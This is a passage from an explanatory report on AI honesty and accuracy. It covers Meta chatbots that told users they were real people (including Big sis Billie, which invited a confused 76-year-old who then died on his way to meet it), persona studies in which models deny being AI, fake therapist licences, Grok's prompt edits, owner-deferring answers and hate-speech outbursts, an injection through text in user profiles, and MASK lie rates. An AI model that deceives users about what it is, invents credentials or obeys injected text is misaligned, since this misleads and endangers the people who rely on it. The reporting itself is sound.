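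Abstention has practical drawbacks too. A model that declines most questions, as Llama 3.1 8B did on SimpleQA, would be frustrating to use. A refusal can also contain false statements. In *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models with questions about things that do not exist, researchers read 64 responses in which a model had abstained. Eleven, or 17%, still contained false or invented information, often about a related subject that the model had brought up.

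### LeCun's alternative

LeCun wants to build *world models*, which learn to predict what will happen next in the physical world. His proposed design is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA, which FAIR developed for images and video while he was at Meta. A JEPA model learns from video in roughly three steps.

1. **Encode.** One part of the network turns the visible part of a video into a list of numbers that represents its content. Another does the same for the hidden part.
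2. **Predict.** A third part uses the first list, without seeing the hidden video, to predict the second.
3. **Compare.** Training reduces the difference between the prediction and the real list.

The model does not have to predict every pixel. If a car drives past a tree, the model's representation can keep the car's position and ignore the movement of each leaf, which nobody could predict. The model could also learn to represent every video with the same numbers, which would make its predictions perfectly accurate but useless, so the training has to prevent this.

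LeCun supports this approach by comparing how much data children and language models receive. *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người*, a Vietnamese news article, reports his estimate that a large language model learns from about 60 terabytes of text, while a four-year-old has taken in nearly 100 terabytes through sight. The comparison may help explain why machines struggle with physical tasks that children find easy. It is less relevant to factual accuracy, because seeing cups fall teaches a child how objects behave but not facts such as the capital of Australia.

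JEPA would not avoid the problem of rare facts either. A chemist's birthday that appears only once in the training data follows no pattern that a better representation could capture. A system that has not retained the date has to look it up, abstain or guess, no matter how it produces its output.

### After Meta

LeCun announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta, and founded AMI Labs to develop world models. *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June that he was raising $1 billion for the company, so he now has a financial interest in the case against language models. He still called them a dead end at a conference in July, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026).

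LeCun's position in October 2026 was narrower than "doomed" suggests. In Seoul he said that the next breakthrough would come from systems that understand the physical world, but acknowledged that language models do well at programming and mathematics, where sequences are more predictable. He noted that a teenager can learn to drive in a few hours, while no company has built a car that can drive itself everywhere. His argument is about physical understanding, and it could be true even if language models became highly reliable on facts. The Korea Herald reported the speech, and IT之家's *“AI 教父”杨立昆：下一代 AI 须理解现实世界* relayed it in Chinese.

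His critics object to the formula and to the lack of evidence. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch article, names AMI Labs as a leading example of companies that disclose little about their progress. This makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether its approach works.

People who build world models also disagree about whether a model should generate the scene itself. Pascale Fung, a co-author of Meta's HalluLens benchmark who now works at AMI Labs, argued in July 2026 that JEPA has a built-in advantage over models that do, according to 雷峰网's *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺*. Eric Xing, president of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, prefers to combine the two approaches. His institute's PAN 2 model, released with open weights in November, predicts changes in an internal representation and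 then turns the prediction back into video. This lets people compare the prediction with what really happens, according to WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026).

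## Why did Meta's chatbots tell people they were real?

In 2025 some of Meta's chatbots claimed to be real people when talking to users. Meta had built them to play characters, and its internal rules did not forbid characters from claiming to be human. A chatbot may invent a chemist's birthday because it never learned the date, but almost any chatbot can correctly say that it is an AI. MASK tests whether models give false answers when they could give correct ones, and Meta's chatbots did this with the public.

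### What Meta's rules allowed

Reuters published two articles by Jeff Horwitz about the chatbots on 14 August 2025. The Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces them among the work that won the two reporters the 2026 prize for beat reporting.

Horwitz had seen a Meta document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Staff and contractors who built and trained the company's chatbots used it to decide which replies were acceptable. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the company's chief ethicist, had approved it. Under the standards, a reply could be acceptable without being "ideal or even preferable".

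These standards allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", in products open to anyone aged 13 or over. It could tell a user that the typical treatment for advanced colon cancer is to poke the stomach with healing crystals, because Meta had "no policy requirement for information to be accurate". It could also write that a living member of the British royal family had a sexually transmitted infection, as long as it added that the claim was untrue. But it could not give definitive medical advice with words such as "I recommend".

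Meta confirmed the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about it, the company removed the passages on romantic conversations with children, which its spokesman Andy Stone called erroneous and inconsistent with Meta's policies. He admitted the company had enforced those policies inconsistently. Meta kept the provisions on false information and on romantic role-play with adults, and declined to release the revised text. Horwitz found no restriction in the document on chatbots telling users they were real people or suggesting that they meet.

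### The death of Thongbue Wongbandue

Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old former chef in New Jersey, had a stroke in 2017. By early 2025 he was often confused, and his wife had booked him a dementia screening. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025) describes his conversations on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a character that Meta itself had created. The first version, in 2023, used the likeness of the model Kendall Jenner and played an older sister who gave advice. Meta deleted its celebrity characters within a year but kept a variant of Billie.

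Wongbandue's first message was the letter "T", apparently a typing error. The chatbot flirted with him from then on, although he never asked for a romantic role-play. He told it about his stroke and his confusion. When it proposed a meeting, he asked several times whether it was real, and it replied, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" It then gave him an address in New York and a door code. On 25 March he set off in the dark to catch a train, fell near a car park, injured his head and neck, and died three days later.

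A warning at the top of the conversation said that AI generated the messages, but Billie's first few texts pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" stayed in small type under the character's name, near a blue tick that Meta uses to show that a profile is authentic. These labels might have been enough for a user who understood them, but Wongbandue asked directly whether Billie was real and got a false answer. His daughter Julie thinks a true answer would probably have stopped him believing that a woman was waiting for him.

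Meta declined to comment on his death or to explain why it let chatbots claim to be real. It said only that Billie "is not Kendall Jenner and does not purport to be Kendall Jenner". Four months after he died, a Reuters reporter found that Billie and other Meta characters were still claiming to be real and suggesting meetings with users.

### Why a model in character denies being an AI

A persona is largely a system prompt that gives the model a name, a life story and a manner of speaking. Post-training teaches models to follow such instructions. If the prompt describes a young woman in New York and a user asks whether she is human, the reply that best fits the prompt is yes, unless the developer has trained the model to make an exception for that question.

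Rewarding longer conversations can add to the problem by making chatbots more likely to flirt and less likely to remind users that they are talking to software. Current and former Meta employees told Reuters that the standards reflected the company's emphasis on engagement. Two of them said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had complained to managers that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta did not comment on this. It has not published Billie's prompt or the details of its training, so outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed.

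Tests of other chatbots show that a prompt alone can make a chatbot tell people it is real. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) includes the instructions for Day, a companion chatbot that researchers built for a study. They instructed Day never to identify itself as an AI and told it that it had a body that could eat, sleep and feel pain.

In *Disclosure By Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested six models, including Llama 3.3 70B, with 20 versions of questions such as "Are you a human?" With an ordinary assistant prompt, most of the models nearly always said that they were AI. Giving them a persona, such as a 20-year-old woman called Jane, cut this disclosure rate to under 50% for most of them. Telling them never to say that they were AI cut it to below 1.5% for all six. Adding a line that required disclosure raised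 it only to under 25%, because the earlier instruction was still in the prompt.

Models from Meta's competitors have the same weakness. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, gave a human persona to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The researchers asked each model five questions, such as "Are you a bot?", repeating each question 20 times, and none disclosed that it was an AI.

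Diep (2025), a Google employee, tried to restore honest answers without removing the persona in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*. Diep told 16 open-weight models that they were renowned neurosurgeons and asked questions about their expertise, such as "How did you acquire your knowledge?" Many described medical school and years of surgery. The table shows how often the models acknowledged being AI. The first row comes from a separate run with the same models and questions.

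| Instruction | Answers acknowledging AI |
|---|---|
| No persona | 99.8% |
| Neurosurgeon | 22.7% |
| Neurosurgeon, described as role-play | 12.4% |
| Neurosurgeon, plus "Always prioritize honesty" | 26.2% |
| Neurosurgeon, plus "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" | 66.6% |

A general instruction to be honest made little difference, probably because it left unclear whether honesty meant staying faithful to the character. The specific sentence nearly tripled the disclosure rate, so most of the models could play a neurosurgeon and still admit to being an AI. The effect varied by model, from a fall of 8 percentage points to a rise of 89.5. Diep's questions never asked outright whether the speaker was an AI, so many of the failures were omissions rather than denials.

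It is harder to tell whether such a model is lying, because the prompt may have changed its view of its identity, as Smith and colleagues suspected with Gemini. That does not excuse the developer, who knows the character is software.

### False therapists and celebrities

Users create most of the characters on Meta's platforms with a tool called AI Studio, which requires very little input. When a reporter for eWeek entered only the word "Therapist", the tool produced a character named "Mindful Maven", a smiling middle-aged woman.

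In April 2025, 404 Media's *Instagram's AI Chatbots Lie About Being Licensed Therapists* described a conversation with one of these characters. The reporter told the chatbot she was severely depressed and asked for its credentials. It invented a doctorate, more than ten years' experience and a licence number, LP94372. It also promised that the conversation was completely confidential, although Meta's terms allow the company to use what people type.

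The Consumer Federation of America, a non-profit group, built its own therapist character and instructed it not to say that it was licensed. The chatbot claimed a North Carolina licence anyway and gave a false number. Apparently, the model had learned that therapists say they are licensed, and this outweighed the instruction. In June 2025 the federation and about 20 other groups complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, and to authorities in every state.

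Meta responded with a script that made the chatbot say it was not licensed if someone mentioned a "licensed therapist". According to 404 Media's *AI Therapy Bots Are Conducting 'Illegal Behavior,' Digital Rights Organizations Say*, characters that had nothing to do with therapy gave the same reply when someone used the phrase. A script like this blocks one false claim but does not make the model more honest about others.

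Reuters' *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission* found dozens of celebrity chatbots, including versions of Scarlett Johansson and Anne Hathaway. During several weeks of tests, they often insisted that they were the real performers and invited the tester to meet them. A product leader in Meta's AI division had made at least three, including two "parody" versions of Swift. Stone said that she had created her characters for product testing, but users had interacted with them more than 10 million times. He also said that Meta banned "direct impersonation" but allowed celebrity characters labeled as parody. Some of the chatbots had no such label. Meta deleted about a dozen of them shortly before the article appeared.

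### When is a false answer part of a game?

People who choose to talk to a fictional character are not deceived when it stays in character. Someone who asks an AI detective where she grew up wants an invented childhood, and a reminder that she is software would spoil the story. But if a person sincerely wants to know what they are talking to, a chatbot that claims to be human deceives them.

Gausen and colleagues distinguish between a chatbot's role and its identity. Under their proposal, a chatbot may answer yes to "Are you my girlfriend?" because that is a role it can play. If the user asks "Are you a human?", it must say that it is an AI, and it can then return to the character. This leaves users in control of the fiction, and the developer does not have to interrupt every conversation with a warning.

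A model may still struggle to tell whether a question is sincere. Someone who asks "Are you real?" may be playing along with a story or may want the truth, and when Wongbandue asked, the chatbot was flirting and sending hearts. A needless admission only interrupts a story briefly, while a false assurance can do much more harm, such as sending a confused man to an address where nobody lives. The proposal also does nothing for people who never think to ask, so labels are still needed.

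### Investigations and court cases

Four Democratic senators had already written to Meta in June 2025 about the therapist characters. The senators accused the company of "blatant deception", according to 404 Media's *Senators Demand Meta Answer For AI Chatbots Posing as Licensed Therapists*. In the letter, which Senator Booker's office published, they asked how Meta would prevent its chatbots from falsifying credentials.

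The Reuters articles prompted Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, to open an inquiry the next day. He demanded drafts of the standards and the names of those responsible for them. Senator Markey's office released a letter arguing that Meta had revised the rules only when the press exposed them. Forty-four state attorneys general warned Meta and other AI companies not to sexualise children, and the attorney general of Texas began investigating whether AI Studio misled people seeking mental health care.

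In September the FTC ordered seven companies, including Meta, Instagram and xAI, to explain how they approve characters, make money from engagement, test for harm and tell users what the chatbots are. The FTC issued the orders under its power to study an industry, so it was not accusing any company of breaking the law.

In January 2026, filings in New Mexico's child-safety case against Meta made public internal messages about the company's chatbots. The state said the messages showed that Zuckerberg had approved minors' access to AI companions despite warnings from safety staff that the companions could hold sexual conversations. Meta accused the state of selecting documents to give a false picture. In March a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million under the state's consumer protection law, but the case was mainly about the safety of its social networks, so the verdict gives little guidance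 on whether a chatbot may claim to be human.

### Laws that require disclosure

Several governments now require companies to tell people when they are talking to a machine.

| Law | In force | Main duty to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Maine | 2025 | Tell consumers if a chatbot used in trade could pass for a human |
| New York | November 2025 | Tell users of AI companions at the start and at least every three hours |
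| California, SB 243 | January 2026 | Give clear notice if a reasonable person could take a companion chatbot for a human |
| China, rules on human-like AI services | July 2026 | Tell users that they are interacting with an AI |

California's law also requires operators to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, that the chatbot is not human. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. A separate California law bars AI products from implying that their advice comes from a licensed health professional. China's draft rules of December 2025 proposed a reminder after two hours of continuous use.

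An operator can meet most of these duties with a notice on the screen. Billie's conversations already had one. A company could therefore comply with much of the wording while its chatbot told users it was a real person, although a court might decide that a notice is not clear if the chatbot contradicts it. The GUARD Act, a bill that Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would require developers to make sure that a chatbot does not claim to be human when a user asks.

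### What Meta changed

Meta had been relaxing its attitude to restrictions earlier in 2025. In March its head of generative AI safety, Ella Irwin, spoke of an "overcorrection" in the industry's safeguards. A month later, 404 Media reported that Instagram was blocking minors from AI Studio, while Meta complained of people who "spend hours manipulating our products into extreme use cases".

After the Reuters articles, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm or hold romantic conversations with teenagers. In October it announced controls that would let parents turn off private chats with AI characters. In January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to the characters until a new version was ready, though they could still use the Meta AI assistant.

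These changes would not have protected Wongbandue, who was 76. Meta has not announced a rule that stops its characters from claiming to be human when talking to adults, and the model spec, which might contain one, does not appear to be public.

### Robby Starbuck's defamation claim

Meta's assistant, Meta AI, has also made damaging false statements without playing a character. In August 2024 the conservative activist Robby Starbuck found that it was telling people he had taken part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. He said he had been at home in Tennessee that day. He complained to Meta, then sued for defamation in Delaware in April 2025, asking for more than $5 million and alleging that the assistant had kept making false claims about him.

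This looks like hallucination rather than dishonesty, since nothing suggests that the model had the correct account and withheld it. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, apologised publicly and admitted that the company's first fix had not dealt with the underlying problem.

Meta and Starbuck settled in August 2025, six days before Horwitz's articles appeared, and did not disclose any payment. Starbuck agreed to advise Meta on political bias in its AI. Their joint statement said the company had made great progress on accuracy but gave no figures. Because the case ended before a ruling, the court never decided whether Meta is legally responsible for what its assistant makes up about a person.

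## Why has Grok said false and slanted things in public?

Outsiders learned how Meta instructed its chatbots only after a reporter saw an internal document. xAI's Grok, which the company calls "truth-seeking", works more in the open. It replies publicly on X, the social network Musk owns, when a user tags it in a post, and since May 2025 xAI has published many of its system prompts. Where the cause of a notorious reply is known, it was usually a line that someone at xAI had put in the prompt, or material that Grok read on X and the web while preparing its answer. In these cases, the model's instructions and sources mattered more than what it had learned in training.

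### Two changes that xAI called unauthorised

In February 2025, within a week of Grok 3's release, users found a new line in its instructions telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". When a user asked who spread the most misinformation, Grok searched the web, discarded the pages that accused either man and answered from the rest. Its answer could therefore mislead the user even if it summarised those sources faithfully. TechCrunch's *Grok 3 appears to have briefly censored unflattering mentions of Trump* (2025) describes how the reporter reproduced the effect once. Grok's visible reasoning referred to an instruction not to mention Trump or Musk.

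Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the change the same weekend. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports his account that an employee made it without asking anyone, that Musk was not involved and that xAI reversed it once people pointed it out. He also said the employee had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". The line's existence is not in dispute, because users could get Grok to show it, but nobody outside the company can check who wrote it or who knew.

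By April, both Grok 2 and Grok 3 had stopped naming Musk and Trump as the biggest spreaders of misinformation on X and instead replied that the question had no clear answer. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) inferred that xAI had changed the models on purpose. That is plausible, since both models shifted in the same direction, but no known line in their prompts explains the change.

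On 14 May 2025, after the second change, Grok began telling users about "white genocide" in South Africa, a false claim that white farmers are the victims of an organised extermination. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* gives the example of a user who asked about the baseball player Max Scherzer's salary and received an explanation of the claim, which Grok called "highly debated". The replies stopped within hours, and many were deleted.

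xAI said that at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the bot that replies on X. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI did not quote the line, but the baseball reply suggests why it had such a wide effect. A system prompt comes before every conversation, so an instruction about South Africa that lacks a condition such as "if the user asks about South Africa" is also there when the user asks about baseball.

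Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported that xAI admitted whoever changed Grok's prompt had bypassed its review process for such edits. The company promised to add checks, publish its prompts and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Grok also questioned the established number of Holocaust deaths that month. The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had not yet explained whether the same edit was responsible.

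### How Grok came to call itself "MechaHitler"

Musk announced on Friday 4 July 2025 that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". Over the weekend the company added two instructions to Grok's published prompt. Grok was to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided it could substantiate them.

By Tuesday Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) describes how Grok linked an X account with the surname Steinberg to a woman in an old video, accused her of celebrating the deaths of children in the Texas floods, and suggested that the surname explained this. When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with such people, Grok named Hitler. That day xAI removed the line about politically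 incorrect claims and stopped Grok from writing text.

Most observers blamed the line they could see, but xAI blamed different lines. In an apology on 12 July, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces, the company said that an update late on 7 July had brought old instructions back into use for 16 hours. It said it had tested the wording piece by piece and found three lines responsible. The first described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second was an instruction to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third was an instruction to reply "just like a human" and keep the exchange engaging.

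These instructions could work together. Suppose someone posts an antisemitic joke and another user tags Grok. Grok has to write something like the joke to match its tone, and add something new to be engaging without repeating the post. It also need not avoid causing offence. Its reply becomes part of the thread, and its next reply matches that too. xAI said the instructions had led Grok to reinforce users' existing leanings, including hate speech earlier in the same thread.

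This account fits the timing, but outsiders could not confirm it. The programmer Simon Willison searched the published history of Grok's prompts and found no trace of the line about offending people (*Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, 2025). Grok 4, which came out the day after the outburst, still had the published line on politically incorrect claims. xAI later kept a version of that line that asked for "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims" (The Decoder, *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*). That suggests xAI did not think the published line caused the outburst by itself. The published line could still have contributed, since it encouraged the same kind of reply, and xAI has not released its test results.

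A single sentence in Grok's instructions can have a large effect because Grok posts so many replies. The Digital Forensic Research Lab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) counts about 450,000 posts by Grok over four days in June 2025, a rate of about 75,000 in 16 hours. Use was much higher by late August, when *Grok in the Wild*, by Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, counts more than 7.1 million posts tagging Grok in one week. The paper also reports that Grok answered about 62% of such requests over three months. Together these figures imply around 4.4 million replies a week, all produced under the same few lines of instructions.

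A faulty instruction about political claims is dangerous because Grok can repeat the same mistake in many replies, whereas a human editor would publish it once. The instruction affects only a minority of replies, since it won't change an answer about a recipe, and most replies reach few people. Half of those that Mei and colleagues checked had 20 views or fewer after two days.

### Why Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions

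Soon after the release of Grok 4, users noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's views before giving its own. Willison (2025), *Grok*, describes a test in which Willison asked it "Who do you support in the Israel vs Palestine conflict" and requested a one-word answer. Grok's reasoning included a statement that it had no personal opinions, followed by one that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence". It searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel".

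The result varied. In a run that another user reported, Grok looked for its own past statements instead and answered "Palestine". When Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", Grok ignored the request for a one-word answer and wrote a long comparison of the arguments.

The prompt did not mention Musk. Willison guessed that the model had connected two facts, that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI. Four days later xAI gave much the same explanation, saying that when asked what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinion, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said "to align itself with the company". Because the two accounts agree, this is the best-supported explanation of any of Grok's public failures.

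It also raises a question of honesty, because a user who reads only the word "Israel" takes it for Grok's own assessment. Only someone who opens the reasoning can see that Musk's posts informed the answer.

Grok's habit of searching also caused a second fault. Grok has no surname, so when users asked for one it searched the internet, found jokes about the previous week's outburst and replied "MechaHitler". xAI responded to both problems by adding lines to the prompt. One begins "Responses must stem from your independent analysis" and rules out relying on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. The other, Willison (2025) reported, is an instruction not to trust outside sources about the model's own identity. These lines work against a tendency the model acquired in training, and xAI said it also intended to correct the behaviour in the model itself.

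### Flattery and manipulation by users

Grok's slant took a different form in November 2025, when it began to praise Musk extravagantly. It ranked him above Isaac Newton for genius and above Jesus Christ as a role model, according to InternetUA's *Grok звинуватив Ілона Маска у педофілії та закликав його вбити* (2026). Musk blamed users for manipulating the chatbot with adversarial prompts. Leading questions can produce absurd praise, but a model that already tended to side with its owner would produce it more easily. xAI's July instruction did not clearly cover the problem, because it concerned opinions taken from Musk, not opinions about him. Outsiders cannot tell how much each cause contributed without knowing how xAI trained the model.

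In August 2026, according to InternetUA, users got Grok to make grave false accusations against Musk and to call for his killing. They had put the claims in their own X profiles, which Grok read as it prepared its replies. This is a *prompt injection*, in which a model treats text it has been given to read as if it were an instruction or a fact. Grok also described the incident as a prompt injection, which matches the reporting.

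The causes of two other episodes are less clear. X investigated racist posts by Grok in March 2026, but xAI does not appear to have published a prompt change or other fault that would explain them. In October 2026 a user asked Grok whether it confessed that Jesus was the Son of God and believed that God had raised him from the dead. Grok said yes, citing "the biblical record and historical evidence", according to Christianity Daily's *Grok AI Affirms Jesus as “Son of God”*. It rejected the account of Muhammad's Night Journey because only Islamic texts supported it. Historians widely accept that Jesus existed, as Grok also pointed out, but they do not treat his resurrection as an established event. Grok therefore applied a stricter standard to Islam than to Christianity. The form of the question may have invited agreement, and no known line in Grok's prompt explains the difference.

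Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies in November 2026 over claims that Grok made sexualised images of real people, including children (News, *Grok child sexual abuse scandal*, 2026).

### What the published prompts let outsiders check

xAI deserves some credit for openness. When it put its prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share files along with a record of every change, it joined a small group. *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*, a news report of May 2025, found that xAI and Anthropic were two of the only major AI companies to have made theirs public. Willison could check that Grok 4's instructions did not mention Musk, and he could read the lines that xAI added afterwards. With most rival chatbots he would have had to trick the model into revealing its prompt.

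But xAI copied prompts to the site by hand, as Willison pointed out, so the published version could differ from the one in use. A small difference could matter, since xAI blamed one line for the July outburst. Willison recommended that xAI publish each prompt automatically when it goes live. Even a complete prompt would not show how xAI trained the model or what a search returned.

The prompts also do not show who can change them. The Independent's *What you need to know about Grok and the controversies surrounding it* reports that late in 2025 a group of Jewish members of Congress wrote to the US defence secretary about the Pentagon's plans to use Grok. They warned of the risk to national security if Musk could alter the answers directly. Babuschkin's statement that Musk had no part in the February change covers only that change.

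Grok has also criticized and contradicted Musk. It has called him the top spreader of misinformation on X, and when Nolan asked, it told her that he amplifies disinformation. In 2025 it said that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016, which NPR's reporting supports. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised to change it. Within weeks, xAI introduced the July prompt, which warned that media viewpoints were biased. Some of Grok's accurate answers seem to have led xAI to rewrite its instructions.

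### How accurate is Grok as a fact-checker?

These conspicuous incidents do not show how often Grok is wrong on an ordinary day. Researchers can study its accuracy when people use it as a fact-checker, tagging it under a post to ask "is this true?" Mei and colleagues classed 21.7% of the 41,735 interactions they collected as fact-checking.

In *@Grok Is This True?*, Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand collected about 1.67 million English-language requests to Grok and to Perplexity, which also has a bot on X. For a sample of these posts, they compared the bots' ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) studied 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026 and had Perplexity judge a sample of the same posts. They also cite later results from Renault's group. The table shows these studies alongside DFRLab's wartime study.

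| Study | Sample | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFRLab | Replies about one AI-made video, June 2025 | The video was fake | 31% of early replies accepted it as real |
| Renault and colleagues, first version | 100 posts | Professional fact-checkers | Grok agreed 54.5% of the time; fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% |
| Renault and colleagues, later version | 188 posts | Three professional fact-checkers | Grok 3 agreed 57.9%; fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% |
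| Wack and Warren | 600 requests | Perplexity | Perplexity agreed with 84.2% of "true" verdicts and 79.8% of "false" ones |

These figures are hard to read as error rates because the fact-checkers often disagreed with each other. If two professionals agree on only about six posts in ten, Grok cannot agree with both of them on the rest. In the first version, the bot on X agreed with the professionals significantly less than they agreed with each other. Versions of Grok that the researchers reached through xAI's interface for programmers did not do significantly worse than the professionals. xAI's models therefore seem capable of better checking than its public bot delivered, though 100 posts is a small sample.

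Wack and Warren's figures look better, but Perplexity is another language model that searches much of the same web, so it and Grok can make the same mistake. The percentages also leave out claims that Perplexity could not resolve. Of the 24,439 posts for which Wack and Warren recovered an answer, Grok judged 40.0% true, 37.9% false and 20.0% mixed, and declined to judge 2.1%. The split would not be so even if Grok simply agreed with whoever posted, or with whoever doubted them.

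Grok's political lean is also less simple than Musk's promotion of it suggests. Renault and colleagues found that people who ask Grok for fact-checks are much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats. Yet Grok, like Perplexity, rated posts by Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often than posts by Democratic-leaning accounts, as human judges did in earlier work.

Grok has done worst on fast-moving news and fake images. In June 2025 an AI-made video of a destroyed airport, presented as Tel Aviv's, drew 6.8 million views. Users tagged Grok 353 times under the post, and it replied 312 times. DFRLab found that its verdict changed between replies, sometimes within the same minute. Some replies placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, and Grok claimed to read "Gaza" in the video, whose only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic. It also judged a fake video of collapsing buildings to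 be real because accurate news reports described Iranian strikes, though those reports did not show that the video was genuine. But Grok was consistent about a rumour that an Iranian general was an Israeli spy, and replied in more than 170 checks that it could not verify the claim.

Most users could not have traced these errors to a source. In Wack and Warren's sample, only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link, and 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches. The rest gave a verdict with no evidence. Still, in an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that AI fact-checks shifted beliefs about as much as professional ones do, although Republicans and Democrats reacted differently once they knew Grok had written the check.

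X also has a human alternative, Community Notes, in which volunteers write corrections and X shows the ones that other volunteers rate as helpful. Grok's answers about the airport video improved after a note appeared, and Grok cited the note 67 times when calling the video inauthentic. But only 3.3% of the posts in Wack and Warren's final sample displayed a note, and Grok gave about thirty answers for each post that did.

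Indicator's *Grok, is this true?* describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who estimated how Community Notes would have developed without Grok. In the three months after Grok's launch, the numbers of contributors, requests and notes all fell below that estimate. This comparison cannot rule out other causes, and Renault and colleagues, who saw a similar fall, do not claim that Grok was responsible. If Grok did cause the fall, it is discouraging the volunteers whose corrections make its answers more accurate.

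## What do xAI's own reports say about Grok's honesty?

xAI has measured how often Grok says something it does not hold to be true, and has published the results in model cards. The share of test questions on which Grok lied fell from 43% for Grok 4, in August 2025, to 0.67% for Grok 4.5, in July 2026. Most of that drop came in a single step, when xAI also changed how it counts lies, so the cards don't show how much more honest Grok has become. xAI's safety framework once limited how often a model could lie, but xAI removed that limit two weeks before it published the 0.67% figure.

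### A limit of one lie in two

xAI issued a draft of its safety framework in February 2025 and a finished version that August. The finished version set a limit on lying that outsiders could check, and xAI kept it in the next version, dated 30 December 2025. To release a model, the company required a dishonesty rate of "less than 1 out of 2 on MASK", the benchmark that compares a model's answers under pressure with its answers to neutral questions.

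This limit was lenient, since a model could lie on 499 of the 1,000 questions and still pass. Of the ten models in the table of March 2025 results, only Grok 2 and DeepSeek V3 would have failed. xAI also did not say in the framework how it would run the test. A model's score depends on whether it reasons before answering, whether its system prompt tells it to be honest, and whether the testers ask each question once or ten times.

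In the December version, xAI said it planned to add limits based on other benchmarks. But the version that took effect on 30 June 2026 has no limit on dishonesty and does not mention MASK, so the rule lasted about ten months.

### The model that broke the limit

About a week after publishing the finished framework, xAI announced Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programmers. Programmers were already using it, because xAI had quietly released it the week before under the codename "sonic". xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reports a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, higher than the 63.0% that Ren and colleagues measured for Grok 2.

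xAI does not mention the limit in the card. It argues that the result does "not currently pose serious concerns" because the model is meant for programming and few people would use it as a general assistant. It also considers the overall risk low because the model has weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that xAI broke its own rule without acknowledging it, and questions why programming should be exempt.

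The objection is a good one because a programming agent changes files and runs commands, so a false report from it could do more harm than a false reply in a chat. xAI said it ran the test because people could use the model for general conversation.

xAI's explanation for the high rate is more convincing. It had trained the model to answer every request that did not clearly show an intent to do something prohibited. MASK counts a refusal as an evasion, not a lie, so a model that refuses less has more opportunities to lie.

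A second model, Grok 4 Fast, exceeded the limit three weeks later. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports a dishonesty rate of 47% when the model reasons first and 63% when it answers directly. xAI calls the difference noticeable but again does not mention the limit.

### The dishonesty rate in each card

| Model | Date of card | Test | Dishonesty rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 20 August 2025 | MASK | 43% |
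| Grok Code Fast 1 | 26 August 2025 | MASK | 71.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 19 September 2025 | MASK | 47% |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 19 September 2025 | MASK | 63% |
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | 17 November 2025 | MASK | 49% |
| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | 17 November 2025 | MASK | 46% |
| Grok 4.20 | 7 April 2026 | Modified MASK | 27% |
| Grok 4.5 | 14 July 2026 | MASK-Rectified | 0.67% |
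| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026, revised 17 August | MASK-Rectified | 1.90% |

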